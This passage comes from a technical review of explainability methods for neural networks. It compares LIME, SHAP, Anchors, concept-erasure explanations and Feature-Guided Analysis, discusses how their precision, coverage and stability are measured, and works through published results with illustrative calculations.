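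Lopardo and Garreau conclude that LIME captures more information than Anchors. This is true for their models that add up word weights, where LIME also scores words that the anchor omits. For their models that depend on particular combinations of words, neither method can be ranked above the other in general, because each misses something that the other finds.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on neural networks, including KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM but not LIME. They built 21 small datasets whose labels follow known combinations of AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true), and added inputs that have no effect on the label. Their main results come from networks that classified every example correctly.

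If the scores reflect the logic, the inputs needed for a label should score higher than the irrelevant ones. The test counted an example as a failure if a needed input scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Averaged over the labels, the failure rate was 26% for integrated gradients, the lowest of any method, 45% for KernelSHAP, and 53% for the worst method.

XOR was difficult for most methods, and a case with two features shows why. Suppose both features are present, so the output is 0, and the baseline has neither. Each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero, even though changing either feature would change the prediction. The only abductive explanation contains both features, and each feature by itself is a contrastive explanation.

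Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried to predict the networks' outputs from the scores. They averaged the scores that each input value received for each label, then classified examples by adding up these averages. With KernelSHAP, these classifications matched the network's on 51% of examples. When they used pairs of values instead, agreement rose to 67%, and pairs did better than single values for all 14 methods. Most methods gave no real pair scores, so they copied the single scores into a grid. The gain therefore probably comes from recording which values occur together.

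True pair scores would also separate the two husky networks. A score for snow and ears can measure how much their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, averaged over images with and without fur. It is −1/2 for network 1, where ears add nothing once there is snow, and +1/2 for network 2, where ears can have an effect only with snow. However, logic that involves many features may require scores for larger groups, which would make the list of scores as hard to read as a list of rules.

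Attribution methods may fail less often on photographs than these rates suggest. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect image classifiers to rely mainly on AND and OR, because an object has several parts, which can appear in several places. They didn't test photographs, but on datasets that combined only AND and OR, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP had the best average ranks. They also point out that a network can classify everything correctly while its numerical output still varies slightly with irrelevant inputs, and an attribution method may be detecting this variation.

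### Sufficient sets of concepts in photographs

Abductive explanations of an image classifier usually consist of pixels, which makes them hard to read and impossible to compare across photographs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "forest" or "taxi" instead. The method splits the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a label. It erases concepts from the embedding and checks whether the head still predicts the same label.

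They find a concept's direction by putting its name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a forest", and averaging the embeddings that the captions get from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They also train one linear map from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's and another back, so that they can erase concepts in CLIP's space and then return to the classifier. A concept's strength in an image is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the image's embedding. A negative strength, such as flight(−), means the embedding points away from the concept.

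The researchers compare three ways to erase concepts:

- **Ortho**, their own method, makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the chosen concepts to zero and leaves the other concepts in the vocabulary unchanged.
- **SPLiCE** rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concepts and drops the chosen ones.
- **LEACE** uses labelled examples to change the embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

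In this setting, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Checking the first definition directly is impossible, because if ten of 300 concepts are kept, there are 2²⁹⁰ subsets of the others to try erasing.

Canizales and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. One check is then enough. If the prediction holds when every concept outside the set is erased, it should also hold when only some of them are.

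Even with this shortcut, there are too many sets to try. One search program tries only single concepts and pairs. Another uses the fact that abductive and contrastive explanations must overlap, so each set it finds narrows the search for the next. The third takes every explanation found for one image and tries it on the others. With Ortho, this third program found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image for correctly classified cars.

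### Counting explanations over many images

The researchers want to explain behaviours, which are groups of images with the same true label and the same prediction, such as deer classified correctly or lakes misclassified as pasture. They find the explanations for each image separately, then count how often each explanation occurs in the group. They study CLIP itself and two older types of image network, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images of land.

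They define an explanation's individual coverage as the share of a group's images to which it applies. This differs from a rule's coverage, which is a share of all inputs. Individual coverage is closer to recall, because every image in the group has the prediction being explained.

| Behaviour | Common abductive explanation (Ortho) | Common contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet18, cars** | flight(−), 88% | wheel and barrier(−), 89% (LEACE) |
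| **ResNet18, misclassified trucks** | taxi, 63% | civic, 75% (LEACE) |
| **CLIP, deer** | hunting, 74% | hunting, 58% (LEACE) |
| **CLIP, frogs** | reptile, 94% | reptile, 99% (SPLiCE) |
| **VGG19, cats** | milk, 57% | agricultural(−), 35% (LEACE) |
| **VGG19, annual crops** | modest, 96% | beach, 92% (LEACE) |

Some of these explanations make sense. Misclassified trucks whose embeddings resemble "taxi" or "civic" (probably the Honda Civic) have most likely been mistaken for cars. But it is hard to see what "modest" could mean in a satellite image of farmland. Either the network relies on something that happens to match the word, or the concept's direction doesn't represent the word well.

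The second possibility is a concern for VGG19, because the maps to and from CLIP's space lose information. In one set of images, mapping to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything lowered the measured strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44 and raised that of "wings" from almost zero to 0.33.

A few explanations usually cover a whole group of images. For each of the four main behaviours, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together applied to every image, and the next best method needed no more than ten. Explanations with one or two concepts also tended to apply to more images than longer ones. However, Canizales and colleagues had already excluded images whose prediction didn't change when they erased the whole vocabulary, so "every image" here means every image that the concepts can explain. For CLIP, erasing all 150 concepts changed the prediction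 on at least 75% of the animal and vehicle photographs with each erasure method.

To check whether the common explanations depend on the choice of images, the researchers split each group in half at random and compared the most frequent explanations in each half. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of explanations in both lists by the number in at least one. If each list has five and they share four, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. They report that the most frequent explanations stayed the same in most cases and that this is very unlikely by chance. But both halves use the same network, vocabulary and erasure method, so an error in any of these would appear in both.

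The explanations depend heavily on the erasure method. Under Ortho, "taxi" alone is sufficient on 86% of car images, while the most common sufficient set under SPLiCE has four concepts and applies to 17%. Contrastive explanations also differ. Erasing "civic" with LEACE changes the prediction on 88% of car images, but the most common contrastive explanation under Ortho has six concepts and applies to 19%. The LEACE result suggests that the network depends on one concept, while the Ortho result suggests that it has plenty of other evidence.

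The counts also don't give rules for new images. "Hunting" is sufficient for "deer" on 74% of the deer images, but this doesn't mean that the network predicts "deer" for 74% of images with a strong "hunting" concept. Each test keeps the parts of the embedding that no concept in the vocabulary describes, and these may contain much of the information about the deer. Canizales and colleagues found that individual coverage fell when they mixed several behaviours, and they take this as evidence that the explanations are specific to one behaviour. A direct test of precision would take all images with a strong "hunting" concept and count how many the network labels "deer".

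### Does restoring a concept overturn the prediction?

Canizales and colleagues tested monotonicity by starting from common abductive explanations found with Ortho, with everything else erased. They restored ten random concepts one at a time and checked the prediction after each step. The prediction stayed the same in 99.1% of checks for lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, but in only 52.5% for rivers that ResNet18 mistook for crops. For the other six behaviours, the figure ranged from 65.5% to 98.9%. They conclude that the explanations hold in the great majority of cases, which overstates the lower results.

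Their published coverages suggest that the problem is more serious than this test indicates. With Ortho, keeping only "plate" preserves ResNet18's prediction of "annual crop" on 99% of images, but erasing only "brown" changes the prediction on all of them, even though "plate" remains. So "plate" isn't sufficient by the paper's definition, and restoring some of the other concepts must have changed the prediction. The table shows the same conflict for two VGG19 behaviours.

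| Behaviour | Supposedly sufficient | Erasure that changes the prediction | Images with both, at least | Predictions kept in the paper's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet18, annual crops** | plate (99%) | brown (100%) | 99% | 70.9% |
| **VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture** | fog, smoke, comet and duck (96%) | sea (100%) | 96% | 99.1% |
| **VGG19, annual crops** | modest (96%) | memorial (90%) | 86% | 98.9% |

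The paper's test could miss these conflicts because it restores only ten of 200 or 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues chose this design because they expected violations to be most likely when nearly all concepts are erased. In these three cases, the prediction also changes when nearly all concepts are present. For CLIP's deer and frogs, the most common explanations don't conflict.

The geometry of Ortho offers a possible reason. If z is the original embedding, the new one is

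r = z − C G⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

The columns of C are the concept directions, and Cᵀz lists how strongly z points along each of them. The list t is the same but with a zero for each erased concept. G⁺, the pseudoinverse of G, corrects for overlap between the directions. If a concept is at right angles to all the others, Ortho just subtracts the part of z that lies along it.

If two concepts are similar, however, erasing one while preserving the other requires a larger change to the embedding. When their directions have a cosine of 0.9, the change is 2.3 times as long as it would be if they were at right angles. Canizales and colleagues removed near-duplicates with a cosine above 0.9, but a combination of 200 or 300 other concepts can match one concept much more closely than any single one of them does. Erasing only "brown" and preserving the rest could then move the embedding further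 than erasing the whole vocabulary, to a place where the head's predictions mean little.

The contrastive explanations depend less on monotonicity. If erasing one concept changes the prediction, that concept is a contrastive explanation whether or not monotonicity holds. For larger sets, the paper proves that the simplified definition gives the same minimal sets even without the assumption. But two of the search programs shorten a set by trying to drop one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, they can stop at a set that contains a much smaller explanation.

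A contrastive explanation can correctly describe how erasing a concept from the embedding affects the prediction, but removing that concept from the photograph may not have the same effect. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the concepts in several contrastive explanations, such as the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. The networks still classified 96% of the edited images correctly. The removed concepts were still present in the new embeddings, probably because the rest of the picture is enough for the encoder to produce them. For example, a ship on a white background may still produce an embedding that resembles "sea".

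## How precise rules are and how much they cover

A rule's precision depends on what its conclusion is about and which inputs it is measured on. Published figures differ on both, so two rules with the same percentage may not be equally reliable.

### What the percentages count

| Figure | The rule is right when | Inputs counted |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision reported by Anchors** | the network's prediction stays the same | altered copies of one input |
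| **Precision of an anchor on a test set** | the network's prediction is the same | real inputs |
| **Precision in Feature-Guided Analysis** | the image's label includes the property | real images |
| **Precision in a formal check** | the network's prediction is the same | every possible combination of feature values |

The invented rule for "dog" predictions matched the network's output on 196 of 200 images, or 98%. If 30 of those 196 images show wolves, a rule with the same conditions but the conclusion "the image shows a dog" is right on at most 170 of the 200, or 85%.

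Coverage varies similarly. With the default settings for text, any anchor of two words that each occur once covers about a quarter of the altered copies, however common the words are in real reviews. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the default code looks for the shortest anchor instead of maximising even this coverage.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define a version of precision for the inputs that a model receives in practice. They call it sufficiency:

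m(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x) ), with x′ drawn from μ among the inputs that satisfy the rule for x

Here f is the model and μ is the distribution of inputs in use. In their example, a program labels a landscape "savannah" and gives "contains a zebra" as the explanation. The sufficiency of this explanation is the share of pictures with zebras that the program labels "savannah", including those for which it gives a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". For anchors, the average of m(x) over all inputs is the anchors' average precision, measured on μ instead of on altered copies of an input.

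A companion measure, consistency, is how often inputs with the same explanation also have the same prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues use only consistency for LIME and SHAP, because a list of scores doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to. SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory because its scores add up to the model's output, but this means little in practice because two inputs rarely get exactly the same scores. On census income data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, and it rose to 0.95 only after coarse rounding made many explanations identical.

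The estimate is low because of how Dasgupta and colleagues estimate both measures. To estimate sufficiency, they take a sample of inputs and, for each input, calculate what fraction of the other inputs that satisfy its rule have the same prediction. If no other input satisfies the rule, they count it as zero, because there is nothing in the sample to check it against. In one test, the same decision tree served as the model and the explanation, so the true sufficiency was 1. When the tree had 2,048 leaves, it took a sample of 4,300 inputs for the estimate to reach 0.9.

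Their result for anchors on film reviews should therefore be interpreted cautiously. The estimated sufficiency was 0.61, compared with 0.71 for a method that picked the word with the largest weight in the model. But 44% of the reviews had an anchor that no other review in the sample of 1,000 received. Some or all of the shortfall may come from these anchors, which couldn't be checked against other reviews.

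### Anchors on real test cases

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a model's output on other cases can be predicted from the explanation of one case. They split each of three tabular datasets into three parts, trained models on the first, explained predictions for the second, and tested each explanation on every row of the third. A simulated user of Anchors made a prediction only for rows where the anchor applied. LIME has no such limit, so a "naive" simulated user applied LIME's scores to every row. The table shows the results for a neural network with two layers of 50 neurons.

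| Dataset | Anchors: precision | LIME without a limit: precision | Anchors: coverage | LIME tuned to equal precision: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| **Re-arrest** | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| **Loans** | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors came close to their 95% precision target on real rows, although the search for them had used mixtures of rows. They achieved this by covering few cases. On average, an anchor for the re-arrest network applied to about one test case in 90.

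The last column shows a simulated user who relied on LIME only when its weighted sum gave a probability above some threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold so that this user was as precise as the user of Anchors. At this matched precision, LIME covered more cases than Anchors on two of the three datasets. It covered more in five of the study's nine combinations of dataset and model.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the test results, which they point out no real user could do. The right threshold also varied from 67% to 91%. The advantage of an anchor is therefore that it specifies where the explanation stops applying, not that it covers more inputs. The users in this experiment were programs that applied every anchor correctly, which people may not do.

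Several anchors together can cover many more cases than one. For a boosted-tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) on the re-arrest data, the average anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues report that ten anchors, chosen to cover as many cases as possible, together covered about 50%.

Lowering the precision threshold also increases coverage. Dasgupta and colleagues used two thresholds to explain a boosted-tree model's prediction that a 38-year-old farm worker earned at most $50,000. With a threshold of 0.5, the anchor applied to 7,438 test records, and the model made the same prediction for 94.8% of them. With a threshold of 0.95, precision rose to 97.9%, but the anchor applied to only 1,690 records, less than a quarter as many.

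### Searching for exceptions

Test data can't show whether an anchor has exceptions among inputs that nobody has collected. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) converted boosted-tree models into logical formulas and used a solver to search for such exceptions. The solver could choose any combination of feature values, even one that no real person has.

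A toy model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one yes/no test per class, illustrates the problem. For a pit viper, which the model labels "reptile", Anchors returned four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model labels it "amphibian". The model doesn't test for hair or teeth, so two of the four conditions have no effect on the prediction.

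A rule that holds for every possible input has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each condition rules out one of the other six classes. Venom is the only feature in the test for reptiles, but the rule doesn't need it because the network predicts "reptile" once the other classes have low scores.

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the explanation of every distinct row in five datasets. They treated the features LIME selected as a rule, and asked LIME for as many features as a guaranteed rule needs.

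| Dataset | Anchors with an exception | LIME explanations with an exception | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in a guaranteed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| **Loans** | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **Re-arrest** | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| **COMPAS (reoffending)** | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| **German credit** | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

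A single exception is enough for an anchor to count towards these percentages, so they aren't error rates, and an anchor with a 95% precision target is allowed to have exceptions. On the re-arrest data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors for their boosted-tree model were 94.8% precise on real rows, which is compatible with nearly all of them having an exception. The table does show that anchors are rarely sufficient conditions in the strict sense, except on the loan data. LIME's figures on the other four datasets may be lower partly because it was given help with the number of features.

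The last column shows that rules guaranteed to have no exceptions have more conditions than anchors. On the German credit data, they average nine conditions, or 6.3 if the solver looks for the shortest possible rule. Most of these rules would apply to far fewer people than a typical two-condition anchor.

### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how common exceptions to anchors are. They used small binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. A counting program estimated how many inputs satisfy an anchor and how many of those get the same prediction as the original input. Dividing the second number by the first gives the anchor's precision over all possible inputs.

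They did this for 300 anchors per dataset, for which Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99. The table shows how much the counted precision differed from the reported precision. "Nearby" inputs differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| **Re-arrest** | 0.25 | 0.21 |
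| **Loans** | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the income data, the counted precision was only about 0.65 on average. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors gives unrealistically high estimates for several datasets. That conclusion is somewhat unfair, because Anchors estimates precision on mixtures of real rows, while the count gives an impossible person the same weight as a typical one. The 0.65 would still matter to a bank that expected an anchor to hold for very unusual applicants.

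The counts are also approximate. With the settings used, the program guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with 80% confidence, although its typical error in earlier tests was about 4%. The method is also hard to extend to large networks. The re-arrest network had only about 25 neurons per layer, but it required a formula with 290,000 clauses. Applying the method to photographs would also require a formula that describes which grids of pixels are valid images.

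Later checks gave similar results. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) tested LIME, SHAP and Anchors on several kinds of model, including binarised networks. Without accounting for known relationships between features, few of the methods' explanations were strictly sufficient, and most of those that were contained unnecessary features. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that anchors with a precision target of 0.95 were neither precise nor short, whether the researchers measured precision over the data or over all combinations of feature values, weighted equally. The anchors often included features that the tree hadn't tested for the input being explained.

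For images, a learned model can replace the formula. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) computed anchors for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s, again with a 0.95 target. It then kept each anchor's pixels and drew the others from a model trained to produce realistic digits. The share of these images that received the original prediction was well below 0.95.

### Rules about what an image shows

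Feature-Guided Analysis, which checks neuron rules against image labels, began with two case studies by Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues. The first used a network that tracks the centre line of an airport runway and 450 images labelled with 12 properties. The second used a network that detects objects for self-driving cars and 4,000 images labelled with eight properties.

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reprint the results next to those of their own replication. Every rule had 100% precision on the training images. The table shows how some of the rules performed on test images.

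| Property | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runway: shadow** | 100% | 69.2% | 3 |
| **Runway: no centre line** | 100% | 12.0% | 2 |
| **Runway: position on the line** | 13.5% | 45.5% | 6 |
| **Runway: no skid marks** | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| **Runway, average of 12** | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| **Driving: vehicle** | 91% | 59% | 20 |
| **Driving: pedestrian** | 70% | 35% | 25 |
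| **Driving, average of 8** | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |

The rule for "no skid marks" had perfect precision in training and applied to 60% of the training images with that property, but it applied to none of the test images with it. Its 0% test precision could mean either that every test image satisfying the rule had skid marks or that no test image satisfied the rule. In the second case, its precision is undefined, and the average precision of the other 11 runway rules is 83.6%.

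The driving results are weaker than an average of 74% suggests. For example, the rules for parked vehicles had 71% precision for "present" and 70% for "absent". Parked vehicles are either present or absent in every image, so at least one of these properties is true of at least half the images. A rule for that property would average at least 50% precision even if it picked images at random.

Formica and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiments, because the runway images belong to Boeing and nobody had released the retrained driving network. They rewrote the method and applied it to handwritten digits from MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a blood cancer. On the digits, the best rule for each property averaged 99.6% test precision and 60.3% recall. On the lymphoma images, the averages were 99.4% and 46.1%.

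They conclude that the method is more precise on their data than in the original study. However, the properties they used were much easier. A digit has a "line" if it is a 1, 4 or 7, and a "circle" if it is a 0, 6, 8 or 9, so each property is a group of labels that the network learned to predict. Six of the ten rules for single digits begin with a threshold on what appears to be the network's score for that digit. These rules may do little more than restate the prediction, like the rule for digit 5 that Gopinath and colleagues gave as an example.

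The lymphoma labels have a different problem. Doctors had labelled 374 whole images, but the experiment used small patches of them, and a patch may contain no sign of disease. The researchers therefore used a network's predictions as the labels and removed the 14% of patches that it scored at 95% or lower. Precision on this dataset measures how often rules agree with that network on patches it classified confidently. Neither dataset tests properties like shadows or skid marks, which a network may represent without having learned to predict them.

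### The cost of higher recall

A rule with 60% recall for one digit covers about 6% of all MNIST images, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the dataset. This is similar to the 7.6% coverage of anchors on the income data.

The ensembles of Formica and colleagues raise recall by joining several paths of a decision tree. The table shows averages over 14 properties of MNIST digits. The precision and recall in the last row are the figures for a single rule plus the reported changes.

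| Rules per property | Test precision | Test recall | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 99.72% | 59.55% | 19.8 |
| **Ten** | 98.83% | 85.31% | under 200 |
| **Enough for 95% recall in training** | about 97.4% | about 92% | 779.7 |

Recall rises more slowly with each added rule because the ensemble starts with the path that covers the most training images. That path covers almost 60% of the test images with the property, while the next nine add about three percentage points each. The gain was largest for "line", where recall rose from 28% to 85%, probably because a 1, a 4 and a 7 produce quite different activations and a single path can't cover all three.

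Precision falls because the later rules are based on fewer training images. A leaf that contains thousands of training images with the same label probably reflects a real pattern, but a leaf with five such images may be pure by luck. Judging from the averages in the table, the second through tenth rules are right on about 97% of the images they apply to, while the rules needed beyond the first ten are right on only about 80%.

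The longest ensembles are also hard to use as explanations. A reader can see why an ensemble applies to one image by following that image's path, but nobody can get an idea of how the network detects a line from reading 780 thresholds on neurons. Formica and colleagues recommend ten rules as a compromise.

The trade-off depends heavily on the network. For another network trained on MNIST, single rules had an average recall of 85.5%, which is as good as ten rules for the network in the table. For one of the lymphoma networks, single rules averaged 4.5 conditions and reached 88.8% recall. Using ten rules raised recall to 98.7%, but precision for one type of lymphoma fell from 99.6% to 93.5%.

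### What a perfect test score can guarantee

If a rule's true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent inputs that satisfy the rule is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A rule that makes no errors on 300 inputs could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without an error. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. For a claim of 95% precision, 59 inputs without an error are enough.

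Two rules with 100% test precision can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. In the ensemble study, the single rule for the digit 3 had no errors and a recall of 70.4%. The test set contains about 1,000 images of a 3, so the rule applied to about 700 images, and its error rate on similar images is probably below 0.5%. The runway rule for "no centre line" also had no errors, but its recall was only 12% in a dataset of 450 images. If it applied to three test images, for example, its error rate could be as high as 63%.

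Only inputs that satisfy the rule count towards the 300. An anchor with 1.1% coverage, the average for the re-arrest network, would need a test set of about 27,000 people. Anchors doesn't need such a large test set because it generates copies that satisfy the rule, but any limit calculated from them applies only to such copies.

The inputs also must not have been used to find or choose the rule. Suppose a researcher tests 20 rules, each with a true error rate of 1%, and reports one that made no mistakes on 300 inputs. Each rule has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on those inputs, so if the results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one rule will do so. The calculation for a single rule would then understate how high the error rate could be.

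Even when the test uses fresh inputs, the limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore special cases such as marsupials. These explanations could be accurate in North America but fail in Australia, and testing them on more North American photographs would not reveal the problem.

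## How stable attributions and rules are

LIME can rank the patches of a photograph differently from run to run, even with the same photograph and network. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should hardly matter changes. There are four such changes, and each needs its own test.

| What changes | What stays the same | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The random seed** | input, network, method | overlap of the top features |
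| **The input, slightly** | network, method | change in the explanation divided by change in the input |
| **The network's weights** | input, method | rank correlation of the scores |
| **The explanation method** | input, network | share of top features in common |

Overlap is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists. If two runs of LIME share three of their top five patches, their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Some researchers divide by the length of one list instead, which gives 3/5 for the same runs.

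Both figures are hard to interpret without the total number of features. In a photograph divided into 50 patches, two random lists of five share 0.5 patches on average. In a table with seven columns, any two lists of five share at least three, so their overlap is at least 3/7.

Rank correlation compares two orderings of all the features. It is 1 if the orderings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

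### Random sampling

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because LIME generates new altered copies of the input each time it runs. SHAP's scores also vary when it estimates them from a sample of feature sets.

Ordinary statistics gives a rough idea of the size of this variation. If all copies count equally, the typical error in a patch's LIME score is about

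2s / √n

where n is the number of copies and s is the typical gap between the network's output and the fitted weighted sum. Suppose s is 0.2 and LIME uses its default of 1,000 copies. The typical error is then about 0.013. Two patches whose scores would settle at 0.06 and 0.05 with unlimited copies come out in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. Reducing this to 5% takes about 8,700 copies. LIME's closeness weights usually make the error larger, because many copies then count for little.

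The instability also depends on the network. If its output is exactly a weighted sum of the patches, s is zero and every run gives the same scores. Consistent with this, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME, cites earlier evidence that LIME can be stable for linear models but isn't always stable for others.

The simplest remedy is to use more copies or average several runs, though halving the error takes four times as many queries. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but repeats the same error. Running LIME several times and treating patches as tied if their scores differ by less than the variation between runs is more informative. With few features, SHAP can avoid sampling, since ten features have only 1,024 possible sets. None of these remedies affects the choice of segmentation, fill-in or kernel width, so stable scores can still be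 misleading.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of scores for input x. Suppose two features score 0.5 and 0.3 for one input, and 0.3 and 0.5 for another input at a distance of 0.1. The explanation has changed by √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, and dividing by the distance gives a ratio of 2.8. L(x) is the largest such ratio near x, and finding it requires a search. Categorical features can't change by small amounts, so for them Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each row only with similar rows in the test data.

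In tests on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, LIME and SHAP gave very different explanations for some nearly identical rows. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, random noise barely affected the probabilities but considerably changed the explanations from seven attribution methods, most dramatically for LIME and for a method that covers parts of the image in turn. A search also found a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that makes its gradient saliency map very different, although the photograph looks the same and its probability only falls from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

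Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods based on altered copies of the input are less stable than those based on gradients. The ranking is uncertain because the methods score on different scales, and doubling every score doubles the estimate, L.

LIME's sampling error can also inflate the estimate. With 50 patches and a typical error of 0.013 per score, two runs on the same photograph differ by about 0.13. If the second run uses a photograph at a distance of 0.01, the ratio is about 13 even if the true scores are identical. The paper doesn't mention fixing the random seed. On the other hand, LIME and SHAP are slow, so the search tried only 40 nearby inputs for them, compared with 200 for the other methods. A longer search might have found worse cases.

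In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for image changes that alter an attribution map without changing the predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. Their program altered each photograph in 300 small steps, with a limit on the total change to each pixel. Among the versions that kept the original label, it selected the one whose map had changed most. One attack reduced the importance of the top pixels, and another moved the map's centre. A third concentrated the importance in a chosen region. For example, it made the map for a truck highlight a cloud above it.

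These attacks change only the image. They worked on simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. Other attacks train the network itself so that explainers give misleading results.

Even random noise had a large effect by one measure. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On average, the maps before and after shared less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. But images at this network's resolution have about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2%. The noise also left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged, so someone looking for the highlighted object would probably notice little difference, unlike with the deliberate attacks.

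### When an explanation should change

An explanation that changes sharply can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their attacks don't show the methods are broken. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one input, and its sensitivity may really differ at a nearby input.

Gradient scores can differ sharply between two nearby inputs and still be exactly right at both. For example, an invented network has two inputs and outputs the larger of 3x₁ and 3x₂. At (1.01, 1.00), only small changes to x₁ affect the output, so the gradient scores are 3 and 0. At (1.00, 1.01), they are 0 and 3. The output is 3.03 at both points, which are only 0.014 apart, so the local Lipschitz estimate is at least 300.

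Ghorbani and colleagues offer a different example, a model whose output is g(w·x), where g is a curved function. If an attack moves every input by ε in the worst direction, each gradient score changes by a relative amount of

ε · ‖w‖₁ · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. They point out that this grows with the number of inputs, which helps explain why large images are fragile. However, the relative change is the same for every feature. The ranking therefore stays the same, and so does the map once the scores are divided by their total, as in their experiments. A map can move only if some features gain importance relative to others, as they do when x₂ overtakes x₁.

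A perfectly stable explanation can still be useless. A method that highlights the centre of every photograph has a local Lipschitz estimate of zero and an overlap of 1. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough for researchers to work out the correct scores. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

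How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of a network that uses both an object and background noise, where the effect of the noise varies between similar images. Someone debugging the network needs to see the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the object needs an explanation that leaves the noise out, which may have to be more stable than the network.

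### Stability guarantees and their cost

Some methods come with a proof that their scores can't change too quickly. The proofs rely on limits to how fast the network's output changes.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves such a result for SHAP. If the network's outputs for two nearby inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them, the SHAP scores never differ by more than

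2 · d^(1/p) · L

times that distance. Here d is the number of features, and p determines how distance is measured (p = 2 is ordinary distance). If the network meets the condition only with a certain probability, the guarantee is also only probabilistic.

The network that outputs the larger of 3x₁ and 3x₂ has L = 3, so its limit is 2 · √2 · 3, or about 8.5. With a baseline of zero, the SHAP scores are 1.53 and 1.50 at the first input and 1.50 and 1.53 at the second. The ratio is 3, compared with 300 for the gradient. SHAP is steadier here because it measures the effect of removing a feature completely, and removing either feature alone hardly changes the output.

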